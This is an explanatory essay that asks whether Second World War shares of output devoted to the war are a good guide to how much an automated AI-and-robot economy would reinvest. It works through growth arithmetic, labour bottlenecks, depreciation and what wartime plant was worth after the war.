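# Why wartime shares of output may mislead about reinvestment in an automated economy

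## What is being compared

At the peak of their war efforts in the Second World War, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan each devoted between two-fifths and three-quarters of their output to the war. Those shares are a natural precedent to cite when asking how much of its output an economy would reinvest in its own growth if artificial intelligence and robots could one day do all the work, including building more robots. A figure of half or more sounds implausible when the United States reinvests about a fifth today, but the war is a well-known case of industrial societies changing the use of their output on that scale.

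The *wartime share* is the fraction of a country's output that goes to the war effort in a given year. The *reinvestment share* is the fraction of output that an economy spends on new productive capital (factories, machines, power stations, robots, computer chips) instead of on consumption.

### The wartime record

The figures below come from Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick. His lecture slides, *World War II* (Harrison 2019), give military spending as a percentage of output for each year of the war. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) measures the same burden in two other ways for every country here except Japan.

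| Country | Peak share of output | Peak share of net product: all war resources used | Peak share of net product: war resources paid for at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% (1944) | 47% (1943–44) | 54% (1944) |
| Britain | 55% (1943) | 57% (1943) | 47% (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | 61% (1942–43) | 76% (1943) | 66% (1942) |
| Germany | 70% (1943) | 76% (1943) | 60% (1943) |
| Japan | 76% (1944) | – | – |

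The first column of percentages comes from the lecture, and the other two come from the 1988 article. The American share rose steeply, from 1 per cent in 1939 to 11 per cent in 1941. Not every power had such a steep rise, and Italy's share never reached 25 per cent.

Military spending here covers both munitions and soldiers' pay, and the mix differed considerably between countries. In 1943 the United States spent three dollars on munitions for each dollar of military pay, while Germany in 1942 spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. Harrison points out that German servicemen got their food, clothing and housing from the military budget instead of from household wages, so higher military spending did not necessarily reduce consumption by the same amount. Some of the wartime share was therefore ordinary consumption counted as military spending, whereas the reinvestment share excludes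 consumption by definition.

Supplies from abroad complicate the figures further. Under Lend-Lease, the American programme of aid to its allies, Washington counted the goods it shipped as its own military spending, and the countries that received them counted the same goods again. Harrison therefore calculated each share twice, first including everything a country used for the war, wherever it came from, and then only what the country itself paid for. Britain ranks above the United States on the first measure, at 57 per cent of national income against 47, but below it on the second, at 47 per cent against 54. Excluding net imports, which came from conquered territory, lowers Germany's share from 76 per cent to 60. For an automated economy that spans the whole world, the share paid for at home is the closer parallel, since the world has no outside supplier.

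The 1988 percentages are also higher because they divide by a smaller total. Net product excludes the output that replaces capital worn out during the year, and Harrison's version also excludes indirect taxes. In the wartime United States these two items came to more than a fifth of gross output, enough to raise a share from 42 per cent to 54. The Soviet gap, 61 per cent against 76, is probably too wide for this alone to explain, and later revisions of the Soviet estimates may account for part of it. The first column is the one to compare with a gross reinvestment share because it mostly uses gross output, although its British series uses net national expenditure.

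The shares also depend on which prices are used. Harrison explains that shares at current prices measure a country's willingness to sacrifice other uses of its resources, whereas shares at constant prices measure shifts in the volume of goods. For the United States in 1944 the two barely differ, at 42 per cent in current prices and 45 per cent in constant prices. In the Soviet Union weapons became cheaper and food more expensive, so the measured burden was much lower at wartime prices than at prewar ones. The Soviet figures in the table use prewar prices.

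### Gross and net reinvestment

In peacetime today, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

*Gross reinvestment* is all spending on new productive capital. *Net reinvestment* is what remains after replacing worn-out and obsolete capital, and only this remainder enlarges the capital stock. The cost of replacement depends on the capital-output ratio and the depreciation rate. The *capital-output ratio* is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, and is about 3 in the United States today. The *depreciation rate* is the fraction of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, for which 5 per cent is a convenient round figure.

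Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a capital stock of 300, and reinvests 30. During the year 5 per cent of the stock, or 15, wears out. The stock therefore grows by the other 15, which is 5 per cent of 300. If output keeps pace with the stock, output grows by 5 per cent as well, and doubles in about fourteen years. In general:

**growth rate = (reinvestment share ÷ capital-output ratio) − depreciation rate**

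With the figures above, 30 per cent divided by 3 is 10 per cent, and subtracting 5 leaves 5 per cent a year. Gross reinvestment is 30 per cent of output and net reinvestment is 15 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to Binder's description of the present. With the same ratio and depreciation rate, an economy that reinvests 20 per cent of its output spends 15 points on replacement. The remaining 5 points enlarge the stock by 1.7 per cent a year. A reinvestment share of 15 per cent would only keep the stock constant.

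### The labour bottleneck

The formula gives the growth of output only if output keeps pace with the stock. In today's economies, output would not keep pace for long at a high reinvestment share, because machines need people to run them. A workshop with ten machinists and ten lathes gains something from an eleventh lathe, perhaps as a spare, and very little from a twentieth. This fall in the value of extra machines when there are too few workers to run them is called the *labour bottleneck*.

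Its effect shows up in the capital-output ratio. Suppose a country whose long-run growth rate of 1.7 per cent is set by its workforce and technology permanently doubles its reinvestment share from 20 to 40 per cent. Growth speeds up for a while, but there are fewer workers for each unit of capital, so the capital stock grows faster than output and the ratio rises. It stops rising at 6, where the stock's growth rate is again 1.7 per cent (40 per cent divided by 6, minus 5 per cent for depreciation). The country is then richer than it would have been, with twice as much capital per unit of output, but it grows no faster than before and must spend 30 per cent of its output on replacement instead of 15. Binder says that more factories would be useless today because nobody would be there to staff them. That is too strong, since countries still gain from more capital per worker, but he is right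 that the gain runs out.

In a *self-expanding automated economy*, machines do the work, including building more machines, so the number of human workers no longer limits output. Because the machine workers are part of the capital stock, investment can add workers as well as equipment. The capital-output ratio then has no reason to rise as the stock grows, at least until land, energy or raw materials run short. The same doubling of the reinvestment share, from 20 to 40 per cent, would raise growth from 1.7 to 8.3 per cent a year and keep it there. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI, likewise argues in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that growth would depend on how quickly the machine economy can copy all its components, and no longer on the number of human beings.

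This changes the reason for consuming four-fifths of output. Today, a society that consumes that much gives up very little long-run growth. In an automated economy with a ratio of 3, each additional percentage point of output that people consumed would lower annual growth by a third of a percentage point for as long as they kept consuming it.

The growth at stake depends heavily on the ratio. The *maximum growth rate*, also called the von Neumann rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate at which an automated economy could expand if it reinvested all its output. With a ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 per cent, it is about 28 per cent a year, which doubles the economy in a little under three years. Binder starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment and buildings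 each industry holds, and replaces the workers with robots and chips. He finds a much shorter doubling time of roughly one year, or under two years with allowance for construction delays. If such an economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

For the simple formula to give a doubling every year, the capital-output ratio would have to be nearer 1 than 3. The national ratio includes houses, offices and shops, and an economy designed to copy itself would build few of them, so its ratio could be lower. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, gives an intermediate ratio of about 2 for American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital. Forethought infers a doubling time of around two years, then shortens it to about one, arguing that automated factories could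 run day and night and be better managed. That adjustment is a guess, as is much else in the note.

The payback time of a single robot is a poorer guide. Binder notes that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Forethought does a similar calculation with a more expensive robot and gets five months. It then raises its estimate to between one and two years, because an economy that doubles its robots must also build the factories that make them.

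All of this depends on Binder's assumption of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to it. Automation would not need to be complete, though. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of people, because workers released from the other nineteen tasks could take on the last one. This holds only if the released workers can do the remaining task. If it takes ten years to learn, production would run short of people sooner.

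The wartime shares are also measured in money, whereas Binder counts physical output. Binder does not convert that output into gross domestic product, because machines that build machines would make manufactured goods so cheap that today's prices would mean little. As in the Soviet case, an automated economy might devote a very large part of its physical production to new machines while those machines, at the prices of the time, made up a smaller part of its spending.

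### AI investment now

Investment in AI is still a small part of American output. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3 per cent over 2009–2024. Not all of that spending is for AI. The 1.2-point increase over the earlier average is a reasonable first guess at AI's part, although it excludes the power plants and chip factories that the boom also requires.

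Company accounts give a figure of similar size. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets more than $210 billion for the same quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which is between 2 and 2.5 per cent of American output of slightly over $30 trillion. These totals include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some of the money goes abroad.

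This is already large compared with past national projects. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak, and that NASA took about 0.8 per cent at the height of the Apollo programme. The spending also strains the firms that pay for it. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. So a few companies can reinvest more cash than they earn while the national figure stays around one-fortieth of output.

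### The inference

The wartime shares should be compared with the total reinvestment share, which is about a fifth of output and includes investment in AI. If an automated economy raised that share to the peak American wartime level of 45 per cent, with a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 per cent, it would grow by 10 per cent a year and double in about seven years. At Japan's 76 per cent, it would grow by 20 per cent a year and double in under four. Binder expects shares in this range. He calls a reinvestment share of one half "arguably conservative", because countries and companies that owned the machines would have to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. He supports this forecast with only one sentence, but his growth calculation does not depend on it.

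The wartime record can serve as further support. The argument is that, because war efforts took this share of output in several large economies for a few years, reinvestment could take the same share in an economy run by machines. The wartime share is well documented, but the conclusion follows only if whatever made it possible to devote so much of a country's output to war would also be available to people who wanted to build more machines.

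## Three readings of the wartime record

People who agree on the wartime shares can still disagree about what made them possible, and so about what they imply for an economy run by machines. On one reading, the record is a fair guide, because rivalry between states could supply the motive again. On another, it overstates what to expect, because people accepted the burden only for a few years and only to survive. On a third, it understates what to expect, or hardly matters, because investors who profit from building machines would not need an emergency to do it.

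Binder argues that both rivalry and profit would raise reinvestment, but he does not base either argument on the wartime shares. The case for overstatement comes from writers on climate policy, a field in which campaigners and scholars also proposed the Second World War as a model. Applying that case to an automated economy is a reconstruction.

### The record as a fair guide

The war showed how quickly an industrial economy can change what it makes. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change*, reports that American steel production reached 1.8 times its 1939 level, aluminium production rose by a factor of 6.9, and magnesium production rose by a factor of 72. After Japan cut off rubber supplies from the Far East, a presidential committee chose a type of synthetic rubber in September 1942. Standard Oil had a plant making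 one of its main ingredients by the following May, and by 1944 synthetic rubber had replaced the lost supply.

Most of these projects used technology that engineers already understood, and Rockoff warns against citing them to support projects that need new inventions. This warning applies less to Binder's forecast, which assumes that production will use 2017 methods once the AI exists.

The American share also rose without a large cut in what civilians consumed. *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality* (Mason and Bossie 2020), a paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, puts the growth of American output between 1939 and 1944 at nearly 80 per cent. Combined with Harrison's shares, this means that for every 100 units of output in 1939, of which 99 were civilian, the country produced about 180 in 1944, with about 81 going to the war and 99 to everything else.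 Measured from 1940, civilian production did fall, by about a tenth of prewar output, but nearly all of the fall was in investment and non-military government work, and household consumption held up.

An automated economy could reach a high reinvestment share in the same way. If output grew from 100 to 180 while consumption stayed at 80, the reinvestment share would rise from 20 to 56 per cent. Binder's simulations of the transition to full automation start from this case, with consumption fixed at today's level.

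Much of America's extra output came from people who had not been working, which weakens the comparison. In 1939, 11 per cent of the labour force was unemployed and another 6 per cent was on government relief work. Mason and Bossie estimate that the war effort absorbed about 13 million people, roughly five million from the unemployed and eight million from outside the labour force. A country can draw on such a reserve only once. An automated economy would not need one, since it can build its workers, but it would have to build the first of them out of output that people now consume or invest elsewhere.

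None of this gives people a motive to save. Binder expects that a military build-up or a geopolitical race would push saving, and so the reinvestment share, very high, because rival powers could overtake one another within a few years. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Forethought also expects rival states to compete for the military technologies that such growth would make possible. But Binder is only describing what would happen if there were a race. He also mentions two developments that would lower saving, attractive new consumer goods and a fear that the future may never arrive, and he sees no good reason to trust any one model of how people would save.

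Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, invokes the war more directly. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, opens with the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that the Manhattan Project had turned the whole country into a factory, and predicts a race to mobilise American industry. He expects many trillions of dollars of spending before the end of the decade. Spread over several years, that is well short of a wartime share. The American peak of 45 per cent of output would now be more than $13 trillion a year.

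### The record as an overstatement

Rockoff doubts that the United States could repeat its mobilisation without a war. He says it depended on an overwhelming consensus that the country faced an immediate threat to its existence, and that only major wars have produced such a consensus there. He thinks people will sacrifice a great deal when a human enemy attacks their territory, but he is not sure they would do the same against a non-human threat.

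The sacrifice also rested on a bargain. Unions promised not to strike, employers promised not to lock workers out, and the government fixed wages and prices. Rationing gave everyone a portion of scarce goods, and the government stopped the production of cars and refrigerators. Households that could not buy a car could save the money and plan to buy one after the war.

This bargain weakened with time, and Rockoff calls price controls and rationing "wasting assets". Manufacturers evaded the price limits by dropping their cheapest products, which forced poorer families to buy more expensive ones, and the black market in meat grew as the war went on. The unions had given their pledge only for the war. After Japan surrendered, strikes spread through the car, steel, mining, railway and oil industries, and the controls soon collapsed. Rockoff links this to a theory of the historians Arthur Schlesinger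 senior and junior, who held that Americans will make sacrifices for a common purpose for a while and then return to their private interests.

Even at the height of the consensus, the American government did not ask people to pay for the whole war at once. Taxes covered almost half the cost. Most of the rest came from borrowing, and some came from newly created money. Rockoff explains that borrowing makes sense in a temporary emergency because the government can repay the debt afterwards. He also believes that the government borrowed partly to hide the cost of the war.

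In an automated economy, the argument goes, people would have to postpone consumption with no end date. In 1944 a family could expect to spend its savings once the war was won. But if each extra percentage point of output reinvested raises growth, the case for waiting another year might be just as strong next year.

Scholars disagree about how much the American public gave up during the war. The economist Robert Higgs argued in 1992 that the apparent wartime prosperity was misleading. Mason and Bossie concede that consumer purchases fell after 1942 compared with the boom just before, but they reply that the fair comparison is with ten years of depression, and that most Americans experienced the war as a time of relative prosperity. Rockoff agrees with Higgs about the statistics, because quality declined and many durable goods disappeared from shops, but he too concludes that living standards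 were not seriously damaged. If so, the American case shows that a high wartime share of output need not cause hardship, but not how much hardship people would accept. Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union had the highest wartime shares, and Rockoff cautions that the United States was unusually rich and flexible.

### The record as an understatement

A shell earns nothing once fired, so a government has to tax or borrow to pay for it, but a machine that makes saleable goods can pay its owner back. Binder expects capital to flood into automated production, with investors outbidding other buyers for machinery and construction workers. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, the build-out would move next door, and the temptation to allow them would remain. His podcast interview with Forethought also covers why competition makes it hard for anyone to stick to low growth. Binder does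 not compare this with the war, but his argument implies that the wartime shares may understate reinvestment in an automated economy, because wartime governments had to overcome people's reluctance to pay, whereas investors in automated factories would be eager to invest.

A few heavy investors could give the world economy a high reinvestment share, provided that they went on reinvesting as they became rich. Suppose two fully automated countries start with equal output, and each has a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 per cent a year. If one reinvests 20 per cent of its output and the other 60 per cent, their combined share starts at 40 per cent. After twenty years the heavy investor, growing at 15 per cent a year, produces about 92 per cent of their combined output. The combined reinvestment share has then risen to 57 per cent, although neither country has changed the share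 it reinvests.

Profit also played a larger part in the war than the usual picture of sacrifice suggests. Rockoff calls the American mobilisation the "gold rush of 1942". The government bought weapons on cost-plus contracts, which covered a firm's costs and added a profit, so suppliers took almost no risk. After tax and inflation, corporate profits in 1940 matched those of 1929, a very good year, and they exceeded that level in every year from 1941 to 1944. High wages attracted workers too, and by one estimate 780,000 people moved to the Los Angeles area in four years.

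Rockoff gives government planning much less credit. The scheme that allotted steel, copper and aluminium to military agencies, for example, took effect after the aluminium shortage was over. Mason and Bossie argue instead that, without central coordination, shortages of key inputs could easily have defeated the whole effort. If Rockoff is right, an automated economy could redirect its output quickly with little state direction, as long as the new activity paid well enough.

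Profit explains why firms made bombers, but the government was a guaranteed customer, buying them with money it had taxed, borrowed or created. Owners of automated factories would have to find their own customers among consumers, governments and other owners. If most output went into new machines, most of the customers would be machine builders, and a new factory would be profitable only as long as those builders expected to keep expanding.

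The profit argument is also weaker than it seems. Binder may be right that some country would always allow the robots, but that country could still consume most of what they made. Grilo (2026) argues more broadly, in a short forum post titled *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The contrast with war spending is also incomplete. Mason and Bossie cite an estimate that in the late 1940s about a quarter of private American manufacturing capital was plant and equipment that the government had built during the war.

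### The same analogy in climate policy

The dispute over climate policy is a partial test because it also concerned whether an effort on a wartime scale could happen without a war. In *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?*, Delina and Diesendorf (2013) began to draw up contingency plans for emergency cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, aiming for global emissions to peak by 2020 and fall close to zero by 2040. According to Masaryk University's *War mobilisation against climate change*, they considered direct taxation and public borrowing, the main sources of war finance, also suitable for rebuilding the energy industry.

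Their plans assume the motive, because they are designed for a scenario in which a sudden climate disaster has already spurred governments to act. In Climate Emergency Declaration's *Laurence Delina*, Diesendorf says that public support is almost guaranteed in a defensive war but seems unlikely for climate action in countries with powerful vested interests in emissions. Delina later proposed peacetime substitutes for war finance, such as a carbon tax and climate bonds. He still named public acceptance of a centralised government role as one of the limits, according to Boston University's *Laurence Delina Discusses New Book, Strategies for Rapid Climate Mitigation*.

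The objection about vested interests takes a different form in an automated economy. Rapid cuts in emissions threaten the owners of coal mines and oil fields. The World Economic Forum's *Climate Action and Waste Reduction* (2016) adds that governments which depend on these owners for taxes and donations are reluctant to act, and suggests a mass movement to overcome this resistance. In an automated economy, the owners of machines would gain from high investment, so their influence over government would more likely favour it. Opposition would have to come from people who wanted more consumption, or who did not want factories and power stations near their homes.

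The objection about duration does carry over. Climate Code Red (2013), a blog that supports emergency climate action, tried to reconstruct a critic's argument that people cannot sustain a united sacrifice for more than a few years without a necessity as immediate as total war, whereas transforming the economy would take decades. Rockoff thinks the Vietnam or Iraq war would be a better comparison than the Second World War for environmental goals that need only a small share of national output each year over a long period. Reinvesting half of output for decades resembles neither kind of war, since the Second World War took a large share for a short time and the later wars took a small share for longer.

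Mason and Bossie reach the most hopeful conclusion for climate policy. Because the war effort came mostly from extra production, they expect a large programme of green investment to take very little from household consumption. But the programme they discuss is much smaller than the war effort and could employ people who were not working. Their argument gives less support to a very high reinvestment share, which would require consumption to grow much more slowly than output even after all spare capacity was in use.

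Other critics object to the language of war. *Torn between war and peace* (Kester and Sovacool, 2017) examines what it means to use the analogy as a security claim, which presents a problem as a threat that calls for emergency action. Delina and Diesendorf replied in *Critiquing the use of war to mobilise peaceful climate action* (2018). A government that called industrial growth a matter of national survival would be making the same kind of claim, and the public would have to believe it.

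The Grist magazine article *What would wartime mobilization to fight climate change look like* observed that researchers had closely studied the technology of rapid emission cuts but paid little attention to how a country would govern them. Work on automated growth has a similar gap, since Binder has to assume how much people would save.

No government has since put anything close to a wartime share of its output into cutting emissions, although the precedent was well known. This is evidence against the idea that people will make a wartime effort once they know their economy is capable of it. It is weaker evidence against the profit argument, because whoever pays to cut emissions receives only a small part of a benefit that is spread across the world, whereas the owner of a machine keeps most of what it earns.

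### What divides the readings

Which reading is right depends on four questions.

1. **What does the output buy?** If reinvested output raises next year's production and most war output does not, people may find a given reinvestment share easier to bear than a wartime share of the same size.
2. **How long does the effort last?** Four years of restraint would enlarge an economy many times over if it doubled every year, but by less than half if it doubled every seven.
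3. **Who must consent, or be forced?** The wartime governments needed taxpayers, lenders and workers to cooperate. The owners of automated factories might need far fewer people to agree with them.
4. **Can high shares persist?** Owners who reinvest most of their income while a rival is close behind may prefer to spend it once they are rich and secure.

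## War output was used up, while invested output produces more

Military spending and investment can take the same share of output but leave an economy in very different states. The size of the difference depends mainly on whether there are enough workers, or machines that replace them, to use the new equipment.

### A worked example

The economy in the earlier example produces 100 a year with a capital stock of 300. If it only replaces what wears out, it uses 15 a year for replacement and has 85 left for consumption. If it then diverts a further 40 per cent of its output for four years, consumption first falls to 45. That is a harsher cut than American households experienced during the war, because this country has no unemployed workers to put to work.

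If the 40 per cent goes to a war, the capital stock is still 300 at the end and output is still 100. Consumption returns to 85. People have given up 160 in all, more than a year and a half of output, and can produce no more than before.

If the 40 per cent goes into new machines and there is no labour bottleneck, the reinvestment share is 55 per cent and the growth formula gives 13.3 per cent a year. After four years output reaches about 170, or 165 if each year's machines come into use only at the end of the year. Once the effort ends, replacement takes 15 per cent of the larger output, and consumption can rise to about 145. People also give up less during the four years, because their 45 per cent share of output grows from 45 to 77.

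*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of how economists model full automation, uses the same formula. The formula ignores shortages of land and minerals, but Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of output below 5 per cent. If resources receive 5 per cent and machines the other 95, output after four years is about 164 instead of 170, only a small reduction.

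### The same effort with too few workers

Now suppose that people must still run the machines, and that neither the workforce nor technology changes. In a common model of this case, each extra 1 per cent of capital raises output by a third of 1 per cent, because capital's share of income is about one third. Output then rises with the cube root of the capital stock, so a country needs eight times as many machines to double its output.

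Reinvesting 55 per cent of output for four years now raises output to only about 115. Much of the gain goes to upkeep, because the larger stock needs 23 a year for replacement.

| After four years | Output | Replacement | Consumption the country can keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of output to war | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 40% to machines, labour bottleneck | 115 | 23 | 92 |
| 40% to machines, no labour bottleneck | 170 | 26 | 145 |

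Reinvesting 55 per cent permanently would not help the country much. Output would take nearly 20 years to reach 150 and nearly 40 to reach 170, which the automated economy reaches in four. Growth would stop when the capital stock was seven times its original size and output 1.9 times, because the country would then need everything it reinvested to replace worn-out capital. People would then consume 45 per cent of 191, or 86, which is one unit more than they consumed before the decades of restraint.

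In this model, lasting consumption is highest when one third of output is reinvested, and even then it is only 99. So a country with a labour bottleneck has little reason to spend a wartime share of its output on machines, even if its people could endure it. The case for a much higher share depends on removing the bottleneck.

The gain from investing also depends on which work the machines can do. Trammell and Korinek consider, as a special case, an economy in which machines build machines without help but consumer goods still need human labour. If capital's share in making consumer goods is one third, a capital stock 1.7 times as large raises consumption by only about a fifth, from 85 to just over 100. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but replies that physical production would still expand. That answers the question of how fast an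 automated economy could grow, but people who mostly wanted more childcare or live music would gain less from holding back consumption than the figure of 145 suggests.

### What the war effort bought

This arithmetic wrongly makes the war effort a complete loss, because it leaves out the effects of defeat. The country in the example could return to consuming 85 a year only because it had not lost. If defeat would have permanently halved its consumption, the war effort saved 42.5 a year, which is not far short of the extra 60 a year that the machines provide. At that rate, the country made up for the 160 it gave up in less than four years of peace.

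Halving is an arbitrary figure, and people feared worse things from defeat than lost consumption. Many would have given up more to avoid occupation or death than they ever would to become richer. The 60 from the machines would also be a gain for people who could already go on consuming 85, and a gain from that level usually matters less than a loss of the same size.

Wartime shares could therefore understate or overstate how much people would reinvest. Investment repays the sacrifice, so people have a reason to reinvest besides patriotism. But in wartime people gave up output to survive, and most investment offers nothing of comparable value. The same people might reinvest far less than half their output for a higher income, even a much higher one.

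### What remained after the war

The war left some productive capital behind, though the example assumes it left none. In 1969 the economist Robert J. Gordon published "$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid". The mislaid investment was plant and equipment that the government had paid for and private firms operated. Rockoff cites Gordon's estimate that public and private spending on manufacturing plant during the war came to about $29 billion, roughly a sixth of one year's output.

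In the example, a sixth of a year's output is about 17, compared with the 160 that went to the war. If all 17 remained useful, later output would rise by nearly 6 without a labour bottleneck and by about 2 with one. Both gains are much smaller than the 70 that the automated economy gains by investing the whole amount.

The effect was much larger within manufacturing. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates from Gordon's data that government-owned plant added 50 per cent to American manufacturing capital in 1944 and still added 32 per cent in 1948. The 1948 figure fits the estimate, cited by Mason and Bossie, that such plant made up about a quarter of the total.

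It is less clear how much of this plant was useful in peacetime. *When the Government Took Over U.S. Investment* (2006), published by FEE, a free-market educational foundation, and based on Robert Higgs's work, gives the most pessimistic account. It cites a 1946 Federal Reserve study that reported a prevailing opinion that about two-thirds of the government's war plants could not be adapted to civilian production. Only a few of the emergency shipyards could be sold for even 12 per cent of what they had cost. In a wartime survey in Time magazine, business executives thought that firms could use only 37 per cent of the government's plant after the war, even if they paid only for conversion and operation.

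FEE also objects that the official statistics count durable weapons as capital, so the wartime investment boom they show consists mostly of weapons. From 1941 to 1945 the American government's net investment in military equipment was $85 billion, at least 90 per cent of it in equipment such as tanks and warships that had little or no peacetime use. The government spent almost $14 billion more on bases and other military facilities, and only $17 billion on industrial plant. Private firms did not invest enough to replace the capital that wore out.

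Some wartime assets did remain useful in peacetime. The government converted two large wartime oil pipelines to natural gas and sold them to private companies. It also sold several aluminium plants to the industrialist Henry Kaiser, who then competed with the former monopoly. A subsidiary of U.S. Steel bought the government's mills in Pennsylvania for 73 per cent of their wartime cost, according to Time, including the rent it had already paid. Those mills extended plants the company already owned, so they were worth more to it than to anyone else.

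*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) studies large new plants that the government built away from the main manufacturing centres for security reasons. Most of them kept operating after the war. Over the next 40 years, family earnings in the counties that received them rose by 5 to 10 per cent compared with similar counties. Garin and Rothbaum cannot tell whether the country as a whole gained, because some of the industry might otherwise have developed elsewhere.

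These findings are compatible. Garin and Rothbaum report that private buyers typically paid a small fraction of the construction cost, so a plant could be a poor investment for the government and still be worth running. Other plants stayed in use because the government kept them to make arms during the Cold War, which the 1946 forecast could not have included. The plants were therefore worth more to the civilian economy than the auction prices suggest, but less than the number still in use suggests.

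Garin and Rothbaum note that firms invested their own money where they saw long-run value, but were reluctant to fund plants whose use after the war was unclear. The government's Defense Plant Corporation therefore built such plants itself and leased them to manufacturers with an option to buy them after the war, according to the policy journal American Affairs.

An automated economy could face the same problem if it stopped expanding. Binder describes an economy at its maximum growth rate as one that makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, but few consumer goods. In the worked example, cutting the reinvestment share from 55 per cent back to 15 means that two-fifths of the capital stock must switch from making machines to making consumer goods. If two-thirds of that part could not adapt, as was feared for war plants in the 1946 study, consumption would rise to about 106 instead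 of 145, still well above 85. Ending the effort gradually would avoid most of the loss, because owners could replace worn-out machine-making plants with consumer-goods plants.

### Learning and productivity

War production might also have left behind knowledge. Workers who build many aircraft or ships of the same design need fewer hours for each new one, an effect known as learning by doing. On an optimistic view, this wartime practice prepared American industry for its rapid growth after the war.

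Field argues that it did not. He measures total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it rose by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4 per cent a year until 1948, when it was about 9 per cent below its 1941 level. Field compares 1941 with 1948 because he considers both peacetime years for the economy. Barely 5 per cent of America's defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

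Estimates for the war years are less certain, because the government controlled prices and was the only buyer of weapons. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. That figure depends on how many older weapons a new one is worth. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24, but flew further and carried more. If it was worth three B-24s, its higher price included no inflation. If it was worth only two, part of the increase was inflation, so bomber output grew more slowly than spending suggests and productivity did worse. Field reports that government statisticians lacked the data to settle such questions and assumed that weapons prices had not changed.

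The bombers also show how learning by doing can mislead. The cost of each B-24 and each B-29 fell as the factories gained experience with that model. Between the two models, however, manufacturers had to replace specialised tools and start again at a much higher cost. Costs were therefore falling almost all the time, but the industry was not necessarily more productive at the end.

Field's estimate may overstate the fall in manufacturing productivity, because he counts government-owned plants at what they cost, minus those the government retired. If many of them were useless in peacetime, manufacturers had less capital in 1948 than he assumes, and their productivity fell by less. Leaving out all the government's plants and keeping Field's other figures gives a fall of about 0.5 per cent a year instead of 1.4. But Field believes he has probably understated the growth of capital, because the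 wartime equipment was newer and had a shorter life. In that case, productivity fell by more than he estimates. On either assumption, it did much worse than in the 1930s.

Field says Gordon remains sceptical of his case. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, mostly accepts it but names atomic energy as perhaps the most important exception. He suggests that success in the war may also have made American engineers and managers more willing to try new things, which is plausible but very hard to measure.

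Field's main explanation, which does not depend on the exact figures, is that most of what workers learned applied to particular products, and the country stopped making most of those products when the war ended. This would be much less of a problem for an automated economy, which would go on making robots and the machines that build them, so the learning would last as long as the expansion did. Binder's estimate leaves out such gains because it holds production methods fixed as they were in 2017.

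Productivity fell in wartime partly because manufacturers suddenly had to change so much of what they made. An economy that moved 40 per cent of its output from consumer goods to machines would face the same problem. If productivity were a tenth lower during the changeover, growth in the worked example would be 11.5 per cent a year in that period instead of 13.3.

### Machines that wear out quickly

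Not all invested output adds to the capital stock, because some of it only replaces capital that has worn out or become obsolete. The worked example uses a depreciation rate of 5 per cent, which suits an economy with many buildings and other long-lived assets. An economy that relied heavily on computers might need less capital for each unit of output but have to replace it much more often. With a capital-output ratio of 1.5 and a depreciation rate of 20 per cent, it would have to reinvest 30 per cent of its output just to keep its capital stock constant.

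| Gross reinvestment share | Growth with ratio 3, depreciation 5% | Growth with ratio 1.5, depreciation 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | −10% |
| 30% | 5% | 0% |
| 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

A high gross share can therefore go with a low net one. When both economies reinvest 45 per cent of output, net reinvestment is 30 per cent of output in the economy with long-lived capital and only 15 per cent in the one with short-lived capital. Both grow by 10 per cent a year, because the second economy needs half as much capital for each unit of output. Above 45 per cent, the second grows faster. The main disadvantage of short-lived capital is that an economy loses much more of it when reinvestment stops. If both economies reinvested nothing for four years, the first would keep about four-fifths of its capital and the second about two-fifths. The second could also never consume more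 than 70 per cent of its output without shrinking.

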